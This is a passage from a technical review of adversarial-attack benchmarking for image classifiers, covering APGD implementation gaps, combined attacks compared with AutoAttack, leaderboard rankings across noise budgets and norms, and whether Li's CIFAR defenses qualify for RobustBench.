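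The two versions of APGD scored 90.9% and 26% on this scale on CIFAR-10, a much larger difference than that between many competing attacks. A claim that a defense "withstood APGD" is therefore incomplete without the library's name. Some library code also crashed under certain conditions. σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD were consistently among the best attacks, though APGD took more computation than PDPGD.

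*Adversarial Frontiers* uses the same measure to combine attacks. All of its attacks search for the smallest successful change, so one run gives the whole curve. A program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the score most per query. The combinations were chosen on 17 networks and tested on 13 others.

With 12,000 queries per image, the combined attacks matched or beat AutoAttack over the full curve on 12 of the 13 networks for L2 noise and on 10 for maximum-norm noise. At the standard budgets, they reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for L2 noise, but 0.2 points less for maximum-norm noise. AutoAttack thus remains a good test at the budget where researchers use it most. The combinations contain only gradient attacks, so a defense that masks its gradients could evade them more easily than it could evade a suite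 that includes Square Attack.

Rankings changed considerably with the budget. Under L2 noise, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places over the range of budgets. Some movement is inevitable because, at a budget of zero, networks are ranked by clean accuracy alone. In the maximum norm, the researchers found only one pair that swapped places solely at budgets above the standard one.

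The choice of norm matters at least as much. When the researchers compared whole curves, one CIFAR-10 network trained on maximum-norm noise ranked first under that noise, but 16th of 20 under L2 noise and 14th under L1 noise. All of these attacks are "linear" in Li's sense, so a leaderboard for one norm is weak evidence of robustness even to other kinds of added noise.

### Where Li's defenses would stand

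RobustBench does not require developers to use the same training attacks. Wong's network, trained with one gradient step per attack, is ranked against networks trained on PGD. This ranking is reasonable for someone who wants the most robust network available, but a higher score could come from the training attack, the data or the architecture as easily as from a new idea.

The leaderboard includes no deformation attacks. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes in a norm as necessary but not sufficient, and list attacks unseen in training as a possible addition. The maximum-norm ranking currently does not show whether a network also resists the deformation attack stAdv.

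As on MultiRobustBench, the three conditions exclude random defenses and most diffusion purifiers. This rules out four of the seven defenses in Li's CIFAR-10 table. A common test would be most useful for these defenses, because their scores depend heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient.

HGD and the defense transformer are eligible, but would probably score about the same as an undefended network. Both had almost no accuracy in Li's white-box test on CIFAR-100, which used the leaderboard's norm and budget, and AutoAttack is generally stronger than PGD-100. The leaderboard would correctly show that neither is secure, but not how differently they handle oblivious stAdv attacks, the difference Li's protocol was designed to measure.
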